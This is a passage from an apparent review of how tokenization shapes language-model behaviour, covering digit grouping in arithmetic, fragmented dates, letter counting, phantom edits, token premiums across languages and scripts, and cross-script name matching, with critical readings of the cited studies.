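| Single digits | 8, 4, 9, 2, 0, 7, 9, 9, 1, 3 | Llama 2, Gemma, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 |
| Threes from the left | 849, 207, 991, 3 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 |
| Threes from the right | 8, 492, 079, 913 | none of these by default |

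OpenAI's recent open-weight models also have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 mainly groups digits in threes. Sources disagree about Qwen3. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) lists it among models that use larger chunks, but the two papers cited above say it uses single digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) also counts two tokens for 99 and three for 100 in Qwen, which is consistent with single-digit tokens.

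Larger groups of digits represent numerical text in fewer tokens. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI chose them so that the model could process more numbers with the same amount of computation.

### One sum with two groupings

Zheng and colleagues give the example 8492079913 + 4877278482, which equals 13369358395. With groups of three from the right, every column has the same place value in both numbers and in the answer:

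| | Billions | Millions | Thousands | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 | 492 | 079 | 913 |
| Second number | 4 | 877 | 278 | 482 |
| Column sum | 12 | 1369 | 357 | 1395 |
| Answer | 13 | 369 | 358 | 395 |

The units add up to 1395, so 395 stays and 1 carries into the thousands. The millions add up to 1369, which carries 1 into the billions. Each token of the answer depends only on the two tokens above it and a carry of 0 or 1.

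Grouping from the left gives a less convenient result:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 | 207 | 991 | 3 |
| Second number | 487 | 727 | 848 | 2 |
| Column sum | 1336 | 934 | 1839 | 5 |
| After carrying | 1336 | 935 | 839 | 5 |
| Tokens of the answer | 133 | 693 | 583 | 95 |

The two numbers still line up because both have ten digits. But the answer has eleven, which moves every token boundary by one place. Its second token, 693, combines the 6 from 1336 with the 93 from 935. The model has to add the columns and then split the result in different places. It also has to determine from the start whether there will be an eleventh digit, because that sets where all the later boundaries fall.

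With either grouping, a model must look ahead, because it writes the leftmost digits first while carries come from the right. Single-digit tokens keep the place values aligned but also require looking ahead for carries.

### How much the grouping matters

Singh and Strouse tested the effect on OpenAI's March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers. They couldn't choose the tokens of a hosted model, so they added commas to the numbers, as in 8,302,080, which forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 percent for GPT-4.

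The commas most likely helped because of how they grouped the digits. Separators such as "#" and "$" worked about as well, so the gain probably didn't come from people often writing large numbers with commas. It probably didn't come from the extra computation that more tokens allow either, because adding spaces or putting separators in the left-grouped positions did not produce the same gain.

GPT-3.5's errors also fit the misalignment in the worked sum. In a larger test of 1,300 additions without commas, the model got only 8.25 percent right when the answer was longer than both numbers. Nearly all of its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the two numbers are the same length, the fourth digit is the one regrouping pushes into the second token, like the 6 in 693. The model got about 94 percent right when the answer was as long as the longer number, even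 though most of these problems added numbers of different lengths, whose groups don't line up with each other. Misalignment with the answer seems to do much more harm than misalignment between the two numbers.

Zheng and colleagues later ran a cleaner version of this test on Llama 3.1 8B. They had direct access to the model, so they could change the tokens without adding commas. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, grouping digits from the right raised accuracy from 36.5 to 70.2 percent with no further training, even though Llama had learned from left-grouped numbers. The model still got nearly 30 percent of the problems wrong, so grouping is not its only difficulty with arithmetic.

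### Arithmetic with and without reasoning

Newer models rarely fail at long additions if they can reason first. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading 2025 models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators or code. The table shows how often three of them gave exactly the right answer.

| Model | Reasoning | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Tokens written per multiplication |
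|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 21 |
| | maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 101 |
| | maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Qwen3 235B | none | 64.4% | 18.2% | 22 |
| | maximal | 92.0% | 64.2% | 5,789 |

With little or no reasoning, no model got more than a quarter of the multiplications right, regardless of how its tokenizer split numbers. With maximal reasoning, GPT-5 did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini's single-digit tokens should make arithmetic easier. This suggests that training and reasoning now matter more than how digits are grouped, but the models differ in many other ways, so grouping may still have an effect. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't check whether the closed models used tools internally, so they treat those scores as upper limits.

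This accuracy requires thousands of tokens for one calculation. A model that can run code doesn't need them, since it only has to copy the numbers into a program correctly. Most products built on leading models can run code, so errors in long sums are mainly a risk when a model answers immediately and without tools.

### Dates cut in the wrong places

A date can be the answer to a factual question, or it can determine which answer is correct. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of asking which team the footballer Omid Namazi played for on 06/10/1990. A model that misreads the year could name the team he played for in another season.

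Tokenizers often cut dates across their natural boundaries. Grouping from the left turns 20250312 into 202, 503 and 12, so the second token contains the end of the year and the whole month. Bhatia and colleagues measure this with a date fragmentation ratio, which compares the model's tokens with an ideal division into year, month and day:

F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × lost separators + 0.05 × extra tokens + 0.30 × θ

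The first two terms count as 1 if the problem occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The last term, θ, is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of token counts, so it is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they share no tokens.

The date October 27, 1606, written as 10271606, should ideally be split into 10, 27 and 1606. Llama 3 splits it into 102, 716 and 06. This loses no separators and adds no extra tokens, but it breaks up the parts of the date, which adds 0.10 to F, and none of the tokens match the ideal ones, which adds 0.30, so F = 0.40. Splitting the date into single digits produces five extra tokens, so the formula gives 0.65, although the paper lists 0.55. Either way, the weights give single digits a worse score than Llama 3's split, even though single digits never combine different parts of the date in one token. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously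 evaluated the measure.

Bhatia and colleagues tested models on 6,500 questions that required finding a fact by its date, recognizing the same date in two formats, or adding and subtracting days. Across six models and four historical periods, accuracy tended to be lower when dates were more fragmented (r = −0.61). GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 70.5 percent for dates between 2010 and 2025, 61.7 percent for dates before 2000 and 58.2 percent for future dates.

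But recent dates are also much more common in training text. Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same rise and fall, although its tokenizer gives every digit its own token regardless of the period. Its lower accuracy on old and future dates is therefore unlikely to come from where the tokenizer splits them. Differences between date formats may not come from tokenization either. GPT-4o mini scored 71.2 percent with dates such as 14/03/2025 and 61.2 percent without the slashes. Slashes change the tokens, but they also mark where the day and month end, which would help any reader.

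### How models put dates back together

Models can apparently join the pieces of a date, much as they join the pieces of a name. Bhatia and colleagues gave Qwen models pairs of dates in different formats and trained a linear probe on each layer to tell whether the dates were the same. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the probes first reached 80 percent accuracy at layer 12 in the smallest model, halfway through the network, and at layer 4 in the largest, a seventh of the way through.

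They conclude that larger models repair fragmented dates sooner. However, for dates between 2010 and 2025, the largest model needed 17 layers, and the smallest never reached 80 percent. It would be strange if models took longer to assemble the most familiar dates, so the test itself may be responsible. Two different dates from a 15-year period share more digits than two from four centuries. On old dates, the probe may have succeeded early by detecting an obvious difference in the year, even if the model had not assembled either date.

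Bhatia and colleagues also traced the order in which a model uses the pieces. When they asked Llama 3 whether 03122025 was a valid date, they found that the pieces 25, 220 and 031 became active in that order, followed by the answer "yes". For most of the 100 dates they traced, the order was not year, month and day. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the order depends on a scoring formula they designed but did not validate.

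In a later study of five languages, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) found that fragmentation was closely associated with errors in date arithmetic in Hausa (r = −0.97) and Arabic (r = −0.89) but barely in English (r = −0.17). In English, accuracy was more closely correlated with how neatly a model's hidden states arranged years in order (r = 0.77). One explanation is that models see enough fragmented dates in English to learn to join the fragments. All of these results are correlations, and neither study tested models on the same date split into different tokens, as Zheng and colleagues did with sums.

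### Why counting letters is hard

Google's Gemma 4 receives "undeclared" as three token numbers, for [unde, cl, ared], which don't show the word's letters. To count the letters, the model must have learned that these tokens contain four, two and four, and then add them up. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 31-billion-parameter version answered 11 instead of 10.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of hiding letters inside tokens by asking Llama 3.1 8B to count how often the most common letter appears in single-token words. Accuracy rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent when the model received the same words as separate characters. Hidden letters therefore cause some of the errors, but about a quarter of the answers were wrong even with separate characters.

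Separate characters also raised the model's score from 49.7 to 57.4 percent on inventing a phrase whose first letters spell a given string, and from 68.6 to 82.9 percent on choosing the right description of a piece of computer code. The second gain is harder to explain, because describing code doesn't usually require spelling. On CUTE, an existing set of spelling and text-editing tasks, separate characters lowered Llama's score by 15.3 points. Text split into characters is unfamiliar input, which can hurt performance more than seeing the letters helps.

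*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) also suggests that the way tokens hide letters is only part of the problem. Counting errors depended more on the length of the word and the number of letters to count than on how the tokenizer split the word. Tokenization mattered more for finding a letter's position, and models did worse when the letter was inside a long token.

Larni and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about tokenization from eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. When the models gave a word's length without reasoning first, accuracy was 97.7 percent for single-token English words and 46.2 percent for words of six or more tokens. But if hidden letters were the main obstacle, single-token words should be the hardest, because one token hides all their letters. The pattern fits better with models remembering the lengths of common words and struggling to add up the pieces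 of long, rare ones. The single-token result is also based on only 44 answers.

Their comparison with random strings is better evidence that tokenization matters. These strings were as long as the English words but had shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters instead of 3.2. The models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference, but another 172 comparisons showed no significant difference.

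### What models know about spelling

Models learn a good deal about the letters in their tokens without being given a list of spellings. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) looked for this knowledge in 16 open models in *Character Information in Language Models*. They put words into a sentence that did not mention spelling, such as one stating only that it contains the word "cat", and trained linear probes on the hidden states at the word. They compared the probes' predictions with the best guesses possible from simple clues such as the word's length.

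In all 16 models, the probes identified a word's first, last and most frequent letters better than the guesses did. About 70 percent of this information was already in the token's embedding, and larger models did not reliably store more of it. For word length, the probes at the word did no better than guesses based on which letters it contained. Information about length appeared at the end of the prompt when the model had to answer a question about it, so the model seems to work out length only when a question requires it.

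Asking a question also made other spelling information easier for a probe to read at the end of the prompt, mostly in the second half of the network, and this effect grew with model size. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the last letter was harder to read at the end of the prompt than at the word itself, while in Microsoft's larger Phi-4 it was easier. Larger models may therefore be better at using what they know about spelling, although a probe can't show whether they use it to answer.

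Datta, Marreddy and colleagues argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) that models often compute the right letter count and then suppress it. They asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to count how often a letter appeared in a word, where the answer was always one, two or three. The models had to answer in a single prediction, with no reasoning. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, and Gemma and Qwen nearly always answered "1". Yet probes could read the count from earlier layers, and some of the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer.

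Acharya and colleagues point out that long words tend to contain more of any letter, so a probe can often predict the count from the word's length even if the model hasn't counted anything. They could measure counts reliably only after choosing words that removed such clues. The late suppression may be real, but the probes don't establish that the model had counted correctly before it.

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, found that subword tokens weaken what models encode about rhymes and syllables. Models had poorer representations of a word's sound when its token boundaries were further from its syllable boundaries. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, [low, est] matches the syllables of "lowest", but [low, e, r] breaks up the second syllable of "lower". Fine-tuning on phonetic spelling improved performance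 on three sound-related tasks but lowered scores on GSM8K and MMLU by about 1 percent. Developers can also address spelling earlier, by splitting tokens at random in training, as a method called StochasTok does, or by building models that read bytes.

### Spelling in current models

In the best-known spelling failure, many models used to answer incorrectly when asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". The Decoder reported on an experiment with two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which both counted best when each letter was its own token. By November 2025, leading models answered the strawberry question correctly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). Small changes could still cause errors, and Gemini answered incorrectly when given an extra "r" in the word and a distracting parenthesis. These were a few hand-picked examples, so they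 don't show how often such errors occur. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained newer models on the strawberry question.

Larni and colleagues' results show that mid-sized open models of 2026 do well on simple spelling tasks. The researchers gave the models four examples, then asked how long a word was, whether it contained a given letter, whether it was a palindrome, and which of several strings was longest. For models with at least 27 billion parameters, 25 of the 32 scores were 90 percent or higher.

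Reasoning helps less consistently here than it does with multiplication. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's score at identifying palindromes from 91.9 to 95.5 percent when the model was given no examples, but lowered it from 95.2 to 88.6 percent when the model was given four. No model scored above 6.75 percent at copying the text between two given character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. That task requires counting through thousands of characters, which a short program does without error. Larni and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do much better.

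### Replacing a word with itself

A model asked to replace a word can also write the same word again in different tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put brackets around 5 percent of the words in news articles, excluding very common ones, and asked open models to replace only those words. Across more than 11,000 attempts, models from every family tested sometimes repeated the original word in different tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues call these cases phantom edits.

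Some phantom edits split a word differently, for example by writing "unbelievable" as [un, bel, ievable] instead of as one token. Most involved a space, such as replacing the token for "February" that includes a leading space with the one that doesn't. In Gemma 3 4B, 72 percent of phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token.

Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models mistake a change of tokens for a change of word. The brackets may explain many of these cases instead. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so a model that copied the word but added or removed the brackets would change the word's token without trying to replace the word.

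When the researchers stopped the models from writing the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to 0–5 percent of attempts, and real replacements became more common. This shows that the models knew suitable replacements. It doesn't explain why they had repeated the word, because blocking a word's tokens also prevents plain copying. Listing the words before the article instead of bracketing them would show how many phantom edits remain.

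## Unequal treatment of languages and scripts

A sentence usually takes more tokens in another language than in English. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, using about 2,000 sentences that human translators had put into 200 languages. They calculated each language's token premium, the ratio of a translation's token count to the English count. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the premium was about 1.5 for Portuguese and 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

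### Why the same sentence takes more tokens

Part of the difference comes from UTF-8, which stores an English letter in one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter in two, and a Chinese or Shan character in three. A byte-level tokenizer therefore needs two merges to turn a three-byte character into one token, while an English letter needs none. One Shan word for "you" consists of a consonant and three marks, which take 12 bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into nine tokens, while the English word is one token.

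The rest of the premium depends on how many bytes the vocabulary fits into each token:

token premium = (bytes ÷ bytes in English) × (bytes per English token ÷ bytes per token in the other language)

Petrov and colleagues report the premium and the byte ratio for the same sentences, so dividing one by the other gives the last factor.

| Language | Bytes relative to English | GPT-4 tokens relative to English | Bytes per English token relative to this language |
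|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.19 | 1.64 | 1.4 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.93 | 1.91 | 2.1 |
| Bulgarian | 1.89 | 2.64 | 1.4 |
| Standard Arabic | 1.60 | 3.04 | 1.9 |
| Burmese | 3.51 | 11.70 | 3.3 |
| Shan | 3.94 | 15.05 | 3.8 |

A text in Shan takes almost four times as many bytes as the same text in English, and each English token holds almost four times as many bytes as a Shan one. Chinese characters also take three bytes each, but they carry so much meaning that a Chinese translation takes slightly fewer bytes than the English original.

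The differences in the last column arise partly because the sample text for most vocabularies is mainly English, so most merges build English words. But differences remain even when languages have equal amounts of text. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenizers on translations of the same text, using one language per script, and token counts still differed at every vocabulary size from 5,000 to 50,000. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers covering 97 languages. Even with the same amount of data and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed far more tokens than others for the same content.

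Spaces explain some of the remaining difference in token counts between languages. Tokens usually can't cross spaces, so a sentence needs at least as many tokens as it has words, and this minimum is higher in languages that use many short words. In Arnett and colleagues' data, the proportion of spaces in a text accounted for about 16 percent of the variation between languages, and letting tokens cross spaces made the counts more equal.

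Morphology, the way a language builds its words, has a small effect on token counts. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish add a separate ending for each grammatical feature, so one root can have millions of forms, few of them common enough to get their own token. Fusional languages such as English tend to combine several features in one ending. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) found that agglutinative languages needed only 3.5 percent more tokens on average than fusional ones when each language had its own tokenizer.

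### Uneven improvement in newer tokenizers

OpenAI's next tokenizer, released in 2024 and also used by GPT-5, has twice as many tokens in its vocabulary as GPT-4's. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) compared the two tokenizers on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages.

| Language | Premium, GPT-4 tokenizer | Premium, GPT-5 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 1.47 | 1.15 |
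| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 1.69 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 |

The large Indian languages improved greatly, but Amharic, the most widely used official language of Ethiopia, still needs almost seven times as many tokens as English. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a premium for Amharic of 7.36 with GPT-5's tokenizer, but only 3.05 with Llama 4's and 2.47 with Gemma 4's. For N'Ko, a West African script, the premium is between 8.7 and 8.9 with all three.

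Somide describes these figures as the cost of expressing the same meaning, but they compare tokens per word, and languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing. Zulu words each carry a lot of meaning, so Zulu's premium with GPT-5's tokenizer is 2.26 per word but only 1.62 for Câmara's whole text. Yoruba's premium is lower per word (1.85) than for the whole text (3.14). The choice of text also matters, since Câmara cites 2.37 for Yoruba from *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), which used programming lessons.

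Câmara also reports that Tucano, a tokenizer built from Portuguese text, needs fewer tokens than all six international tokenizers for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South, but the numbers don't support this. A premium compares a language's token count with that of English under the same tokenizer, so it also falls when the tokenizer needs more tokens for English. Tucano needs about 1.6 times as many tokens for the English text as for the Portuguese one. Its low premium for Guarani may therefore be due more to a high token count for English than to a low one for Guarani.

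### Price and usable context

Providers usually charge by the token, so an Amharic document costs nearly seven times as much to process with GPT-5 as its English translation. Generating a reply also takes longer, roughly in proportion to its tokens. The choice of model can matter more than the language, however. By Somide's estimate, a service handling a million Amharic queries a month would pay about $1.35 million a year with GPT-5 and $49,500 with Gemma 4, which is less than the $182,700 that the same service would pay for English with GPT-5. (These estimates assume the same number of words in both languages.)

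A model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, used to restrict some languages severely. ChatGPT's limit in 2023 was 4,096 tokens. Ahia and colleagues found that most news articles in Telugu and Amharic left no room for even one worked example of summarization. ChatGPT generally did better with examples, so speakers of these languages probably got worse results as well as higher bills. BLOOMZ, the second model in the study, did not benefit from examples.

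A 128,000-token window holds about as much text in Amharic, at a premium of 6.76, as 19,000 tokens hold in English. That is plenty for a conversation but can be too little for a long contract or a system that adds many retrieved documents to each question.

### Re-splitting text in 27 languages

Higher costs don't necessarily mean wrong answers. Ghosh and Jyothi tested how much models depend on particular token boundaries in 27 languages. They split text into tokens at random or into single characters, repeating the kind of test that Zheng and colleagues had run in English. Four of the six tasks were multiple-choice, and the other two required short answers to arithmetic problems and to questions about a passage. The table gives the average score and the relative drop, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent would count as 25 percent.

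| Model | Score with standard tokens | Drop with random tokens | Drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

English was among the most stable languages. Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions stayed close to normal in English even when the text was split into very small pieces, but it fell much more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

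Ghosh and Jyothi report that models are more sensitive to re-splitting in languages with more tokens per word. One plausible reason is that a model must assemble most words in these languages from several tokens and has less training text from which to learn how. Random re-splitting then breaks up the few combinations it has learned well. English training data probably contains enough misspellings, unusual capitals and broken words for the model to learn to recognize a word in several forms.

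The evidence that fragmentation is the cause is weak, though. Ghosh and Jyothi's regression compares questions within a language, not across languages. More tokens per word went with more errors after re-splitting in English (a coefficient of −1.11) and Chinese (−0.97), but hardly at all in Basque (−0.14), one of the languages that suffered most. They acknowledge that they can't separate fragmentation from the amount of training text in each language. Re-splitting also does little harm in English, where it could do the most because most words start out as one token. This suggests that familiarity with the language matters a great deal.

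They also checked whether the extra length of re-split text caused the drops in accuracy by testing only alternatives within 5 percent of the normal length. Accuracy on the science questions fell by 7.8 points in Hungarian and 4.5 in Basque, but by only 0.1 in English, and it rose slightly in French. Across 24 languages, the average drop for alternatives of normal length or slightly longer was just under 3 points. Changing the boundaries can therefore reduce accuracy without making the text much longer. But an alternative this close to the normal length probably leaves most words intact, so the test doesn't show how much of the larger drops came from length.

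The main results leave out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Armenian, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Qwen has only about 13 possible tokenizations for a Gujarati sentence, compared with roughly 10^60 in Gemma, and just one for many Armenian sentences. Llama doesn't officially support these languages, so only Gemma allowed a meaningful test. In seven of the nine, random tokenization lowered accuracy on the science questions by an average of 4.2 points in Qwen and 7.6 in Gemma. A small drop therefore doesn't show that a model handles a language well, because the language may have no larger tokens left to break.

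### One person's names in two scripts

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names belonged to the same person. They collected 601 pairs from Wikidata, each consisting of a person's usual name and a pseudonym, birth name or other alias. Every name had an established spelling in both the Latin alphabet and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The researchers also paired each name with that of a different person, nearly always someone with the same occupation. Each question came in three wordings, with the letters for "yes" and "no" in both orders.

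With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1 percent of the matching pairs when both names were in Latin letters and only 8.5 percent when both were in Devanagari. Other models also did better with Latin letters, but they made different kinds of mistakes:

| Model | Same person, Devanagari | Same person, Latin | Different people, Devanagari | Different people, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
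| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5% | 35.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.3% | 40.1% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 75.2% | 82.0% | 65.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% | 96.6% | 25.2% | 34.1% |

Qwen and Mistral output "no" for almost every pair, while Gemma outputs "yes" for most pairs, including most of the wrong ones. Sarvam-M, which its developers adapted to Indian languages, has a much smaller gap than Mistral but accepts many more false matches. Gopal and colleagues set aside Llama's results in Marathi and Hindi because it tended to choose the same letter regardless of the question.

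They repeated the test on Qwen with 374 of the pairs in Malayalam, which has a different script and belongs to another language family. With questions in Malayalam, Qwen recognized 5.3 percent of matching pairs in Malayalam script and 48.8 percent in Latin script. Transliteration software produced most of the Malayalam spellings. A Malayalam speaker checked them, but some may still have been unfamiliar to the model.

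Qwen's tokenizer splits the Devanagari names into about three times as many tokens as the Latin ones. To test whether this fragmentation hurts the model's performance, Gopal and colleagues converted the Devanagari names to Latin letters with five automatic methods, which shortened them from an average of 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4. The model did not reliably improve with these conversions, but it did with the established Latin spellings, which the automatic methods reproduced for less than 5 percent of names.

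This shows that fewer tokens aren't enough, but fragmentation could still be harmful. The automatic spellings were unfamiliar as well as shorter, and the unfamiliarity could have canceled a benefit from the shorter length. Two other results also suggest that token length isn't the main cause. Gemma and Llama use far fewer tokens than Qwen for Devanagari text, yet their answers still depend on the script. With questions in English, Qwen recognized 66.0 percent of matching pairs when only the second name was in Devanagari, compared with 56.3 percent when both were in Latin letters.

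Much of the loss comes from where the model draws the line between "yes" and "no". It gives each answer a score and chooses the higher one, so it says "yes" when

m = score for "yes" − score for "no"

is above zero. Suppose two matching pairs have values of −1 and −2, and two non-matching pairs have −6 and −7. The model rejects all four, although it ranks them perfectly, and a cutoff of −4 would sort them correctly.

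Qwen's scores for Devanagari names follow this pattern. Gopal and colleagues chose a new cutoff using one set of names and tested it on 120 others. With the new cutoff, the model recognized 80.8 percent of matching pairs, up from 5.8 percent, while false matches rose only from 0.8 to 5.0 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs, rose from 52.5 to 87.9 percent. A linear probe trained on the model's hidden states for Latin-script names reached 93.3 percent on the Devanagari names, so the new cutoff closed 87 percent of the accuracy gap between the model's original answers and the probe's.

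The high scores don't prove that the model encodes who these people are, because two names for one person often look alike. A program that only compared spellings also reached 93.3 percent. When the researchers chose non-matching names with more similar spellings, the program's score fell to 79.6 percent, while a probe at another position in the prompt scored 90.8 percent. The hidden states therefore contain more than the simple similarities the program measured, but this extra information could still be about spelling.

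Script also affects the ranking, though less. Qwen's AUROC was higher for names in Latin script, by 0.037 over Devanagari in the Marathi test and by 0.065 over Malayalam script in the Malayalam test. A new cutoff can't fix pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The cutoff also has to suit the language and prompt, as with the confidence scores that changed with the words before an answer.

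Changing the model's internal activations also improved its answers. This worked best at the hidden state of the second name, in the middle layers. Adding a fixed vector there, learned from other people's names, raised recognition of matching pairs from 6.5 to 33.5 percent and left accuracy on pairs of different people at 98.5 percent. Much of this gain again came from making the model more likely to answer "yes".

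### Supplying the English name

A model can also answer the same factual question differently in different languages because it fails to connect two forms of a name. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For each pair of languages, they measured consistency as the number of facts the model got right in both, divided by the number it got right in at least one. If a model answers 60 questions correctly in French and 40 in Japanese, including 30 it answers correctly in both, its consistency is 30 ÷ 70, or 43 percent.

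They also asked each model to translate the names in these facts. The better it translated the subjects' names between two languages, the more consistent its answers were, with correlations generally above 0.7. Models rarely gave consistent answers about a fact if they could translate neither the subject nor the answer.

When Liu and colleagues put the English name of the subject into a prompt in another language, accuracy and consistency improved substantially, especially in models trained mostly on English. Where the English name helped, the model had evidently stored the fact but could not retrieve it from the name in the other language. This agrees with what Nishida and colleagues found for aliases within English. The improvement doesn't show that tokenization caused the problem, because an English name usually has fewer tokens and also appears in far more training text. Splitting the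 English name into as many tokens as the original name would help separate these two explanations.

### Shared bytes in Chinese characters

Chinese provides more direct evidence that tokens can influence the meaning a model assigns to a word. Most characters contain a semantic radical, a part that often hints at the character's meaning. For example, the characters for "tea" and "stem" both contain the grass radical. The UTF-8 standard arranges characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes. If a tokenizer splits these characters, they often begin with the same token.

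The first token of a Chinese character doesn't always match its radical, so the effects of the two can be tested separately. In GPT-4o, the characters for "camel" and "tailbone" begin with the same token but have different radicals, horse and bone. "Camel" also shares the horse radical with a character that begins with a different token. *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) used groups of characters like these to test GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models had to say whether two characters shared a radical, rate how similar their meanings were, and pick the odd one out of five. In all three tasks, sharing a first token affected the models' judgments even when the radicals differed.

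Splitting characters also had an advantage, since the models judged them more accurately as three separate bytes than as single tokens. Rarity would predict the opposite, because common characters are the most likely to have their own token. A single token hides the bytes that give clues to the radical, much as it hides the letters of an English word. Shared tokens had a similar influence in 12 European languages, where Haslett found that the models grouped words partly by their last token, even when it did not match the grammatical ending.

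These experiments are good evidence that tokens themselves affect a model's judgments, since the misleading bytes have nothing to do with meaning. But the tasks were designed to be sensitive to small influences, so the experiments don't show that a model would get a fact about camels wrong because "tailbone" begins with the same token.

### Tokenization or too little training text

Languages with high token premiums also tend to have little text on the internet, so a model may do badly in them simply because it was trained on less of their text. Arnett and Bergen make the best case for this explanation. They set out to explain why models predict text less well in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones, a known gap that held even among 1,989 small single-language models trained on matching numbers of tokens.

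Neither of the tokenization explanations tested accounted for much of the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages. If bad word splits were responsible, tokenizers should miss more of the boundaries between stems and endings in agglutinative languages, but they found 66 percent of those boundaries there and 53 percent in fusional languages. The number of tokens a text needed was not significantly related to how well the model predicted it. How evenly a language used its vocabulary explained a little of the gap.

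Arnett and Bergen then compared models whose training data had been scaled by the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content. If a language needs three times as many bytes as English, its model gets 30 megabytes of text for every 10 the English model gets. Among these models, the average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They conclude that differences in the amount of data explain the gap.

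Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, argue that this conclusion goes too far. The adjusted models also had different tokenizers, vocabulary sizes and languages, any of which could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all the tests. A p-value of 0.077 doesn't show that the gap is gone. Perplexities aren't directly comparable across languages, since even within one language the same meaning can be worded more or less predictably. The boundary test covered only the point where a stem meets its endings, but tokenizers usually miss more of the boundaries between endings, which are common in agglutinative languages.

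Poelman and colleagues suggest another explanation, that prediction is harder when more distinct tokens could plausibly follow each token. Agglutinative languages scored highest on their measure of this. They did not test whether the measure predicts a model's performance, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Their criticisms weaken the case that data size is the cause, but they don't establish that tokenization is. The doubters can also cite experiments in English by Schmidt and others, mentioned by Arnett and colleagues, that found no relationship between the number of tokens a text needs and how well a model performs. But Arnett and Bergen's tests of tokenization used a separate tokenizer for each language, while a commercial model has one vocabulary for all of them. A language with little text then gets few tokens of its own as well as little training, a disadvantage that tests on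 single-language models can't detect. Lesci and colleagues cite 2021 work by Rust and others in which giving languages their own tokenizers closed much of the gap between multilingual and single-language models. They add that their own results for strings near the vocabulary cutoff are consistent with that finding.

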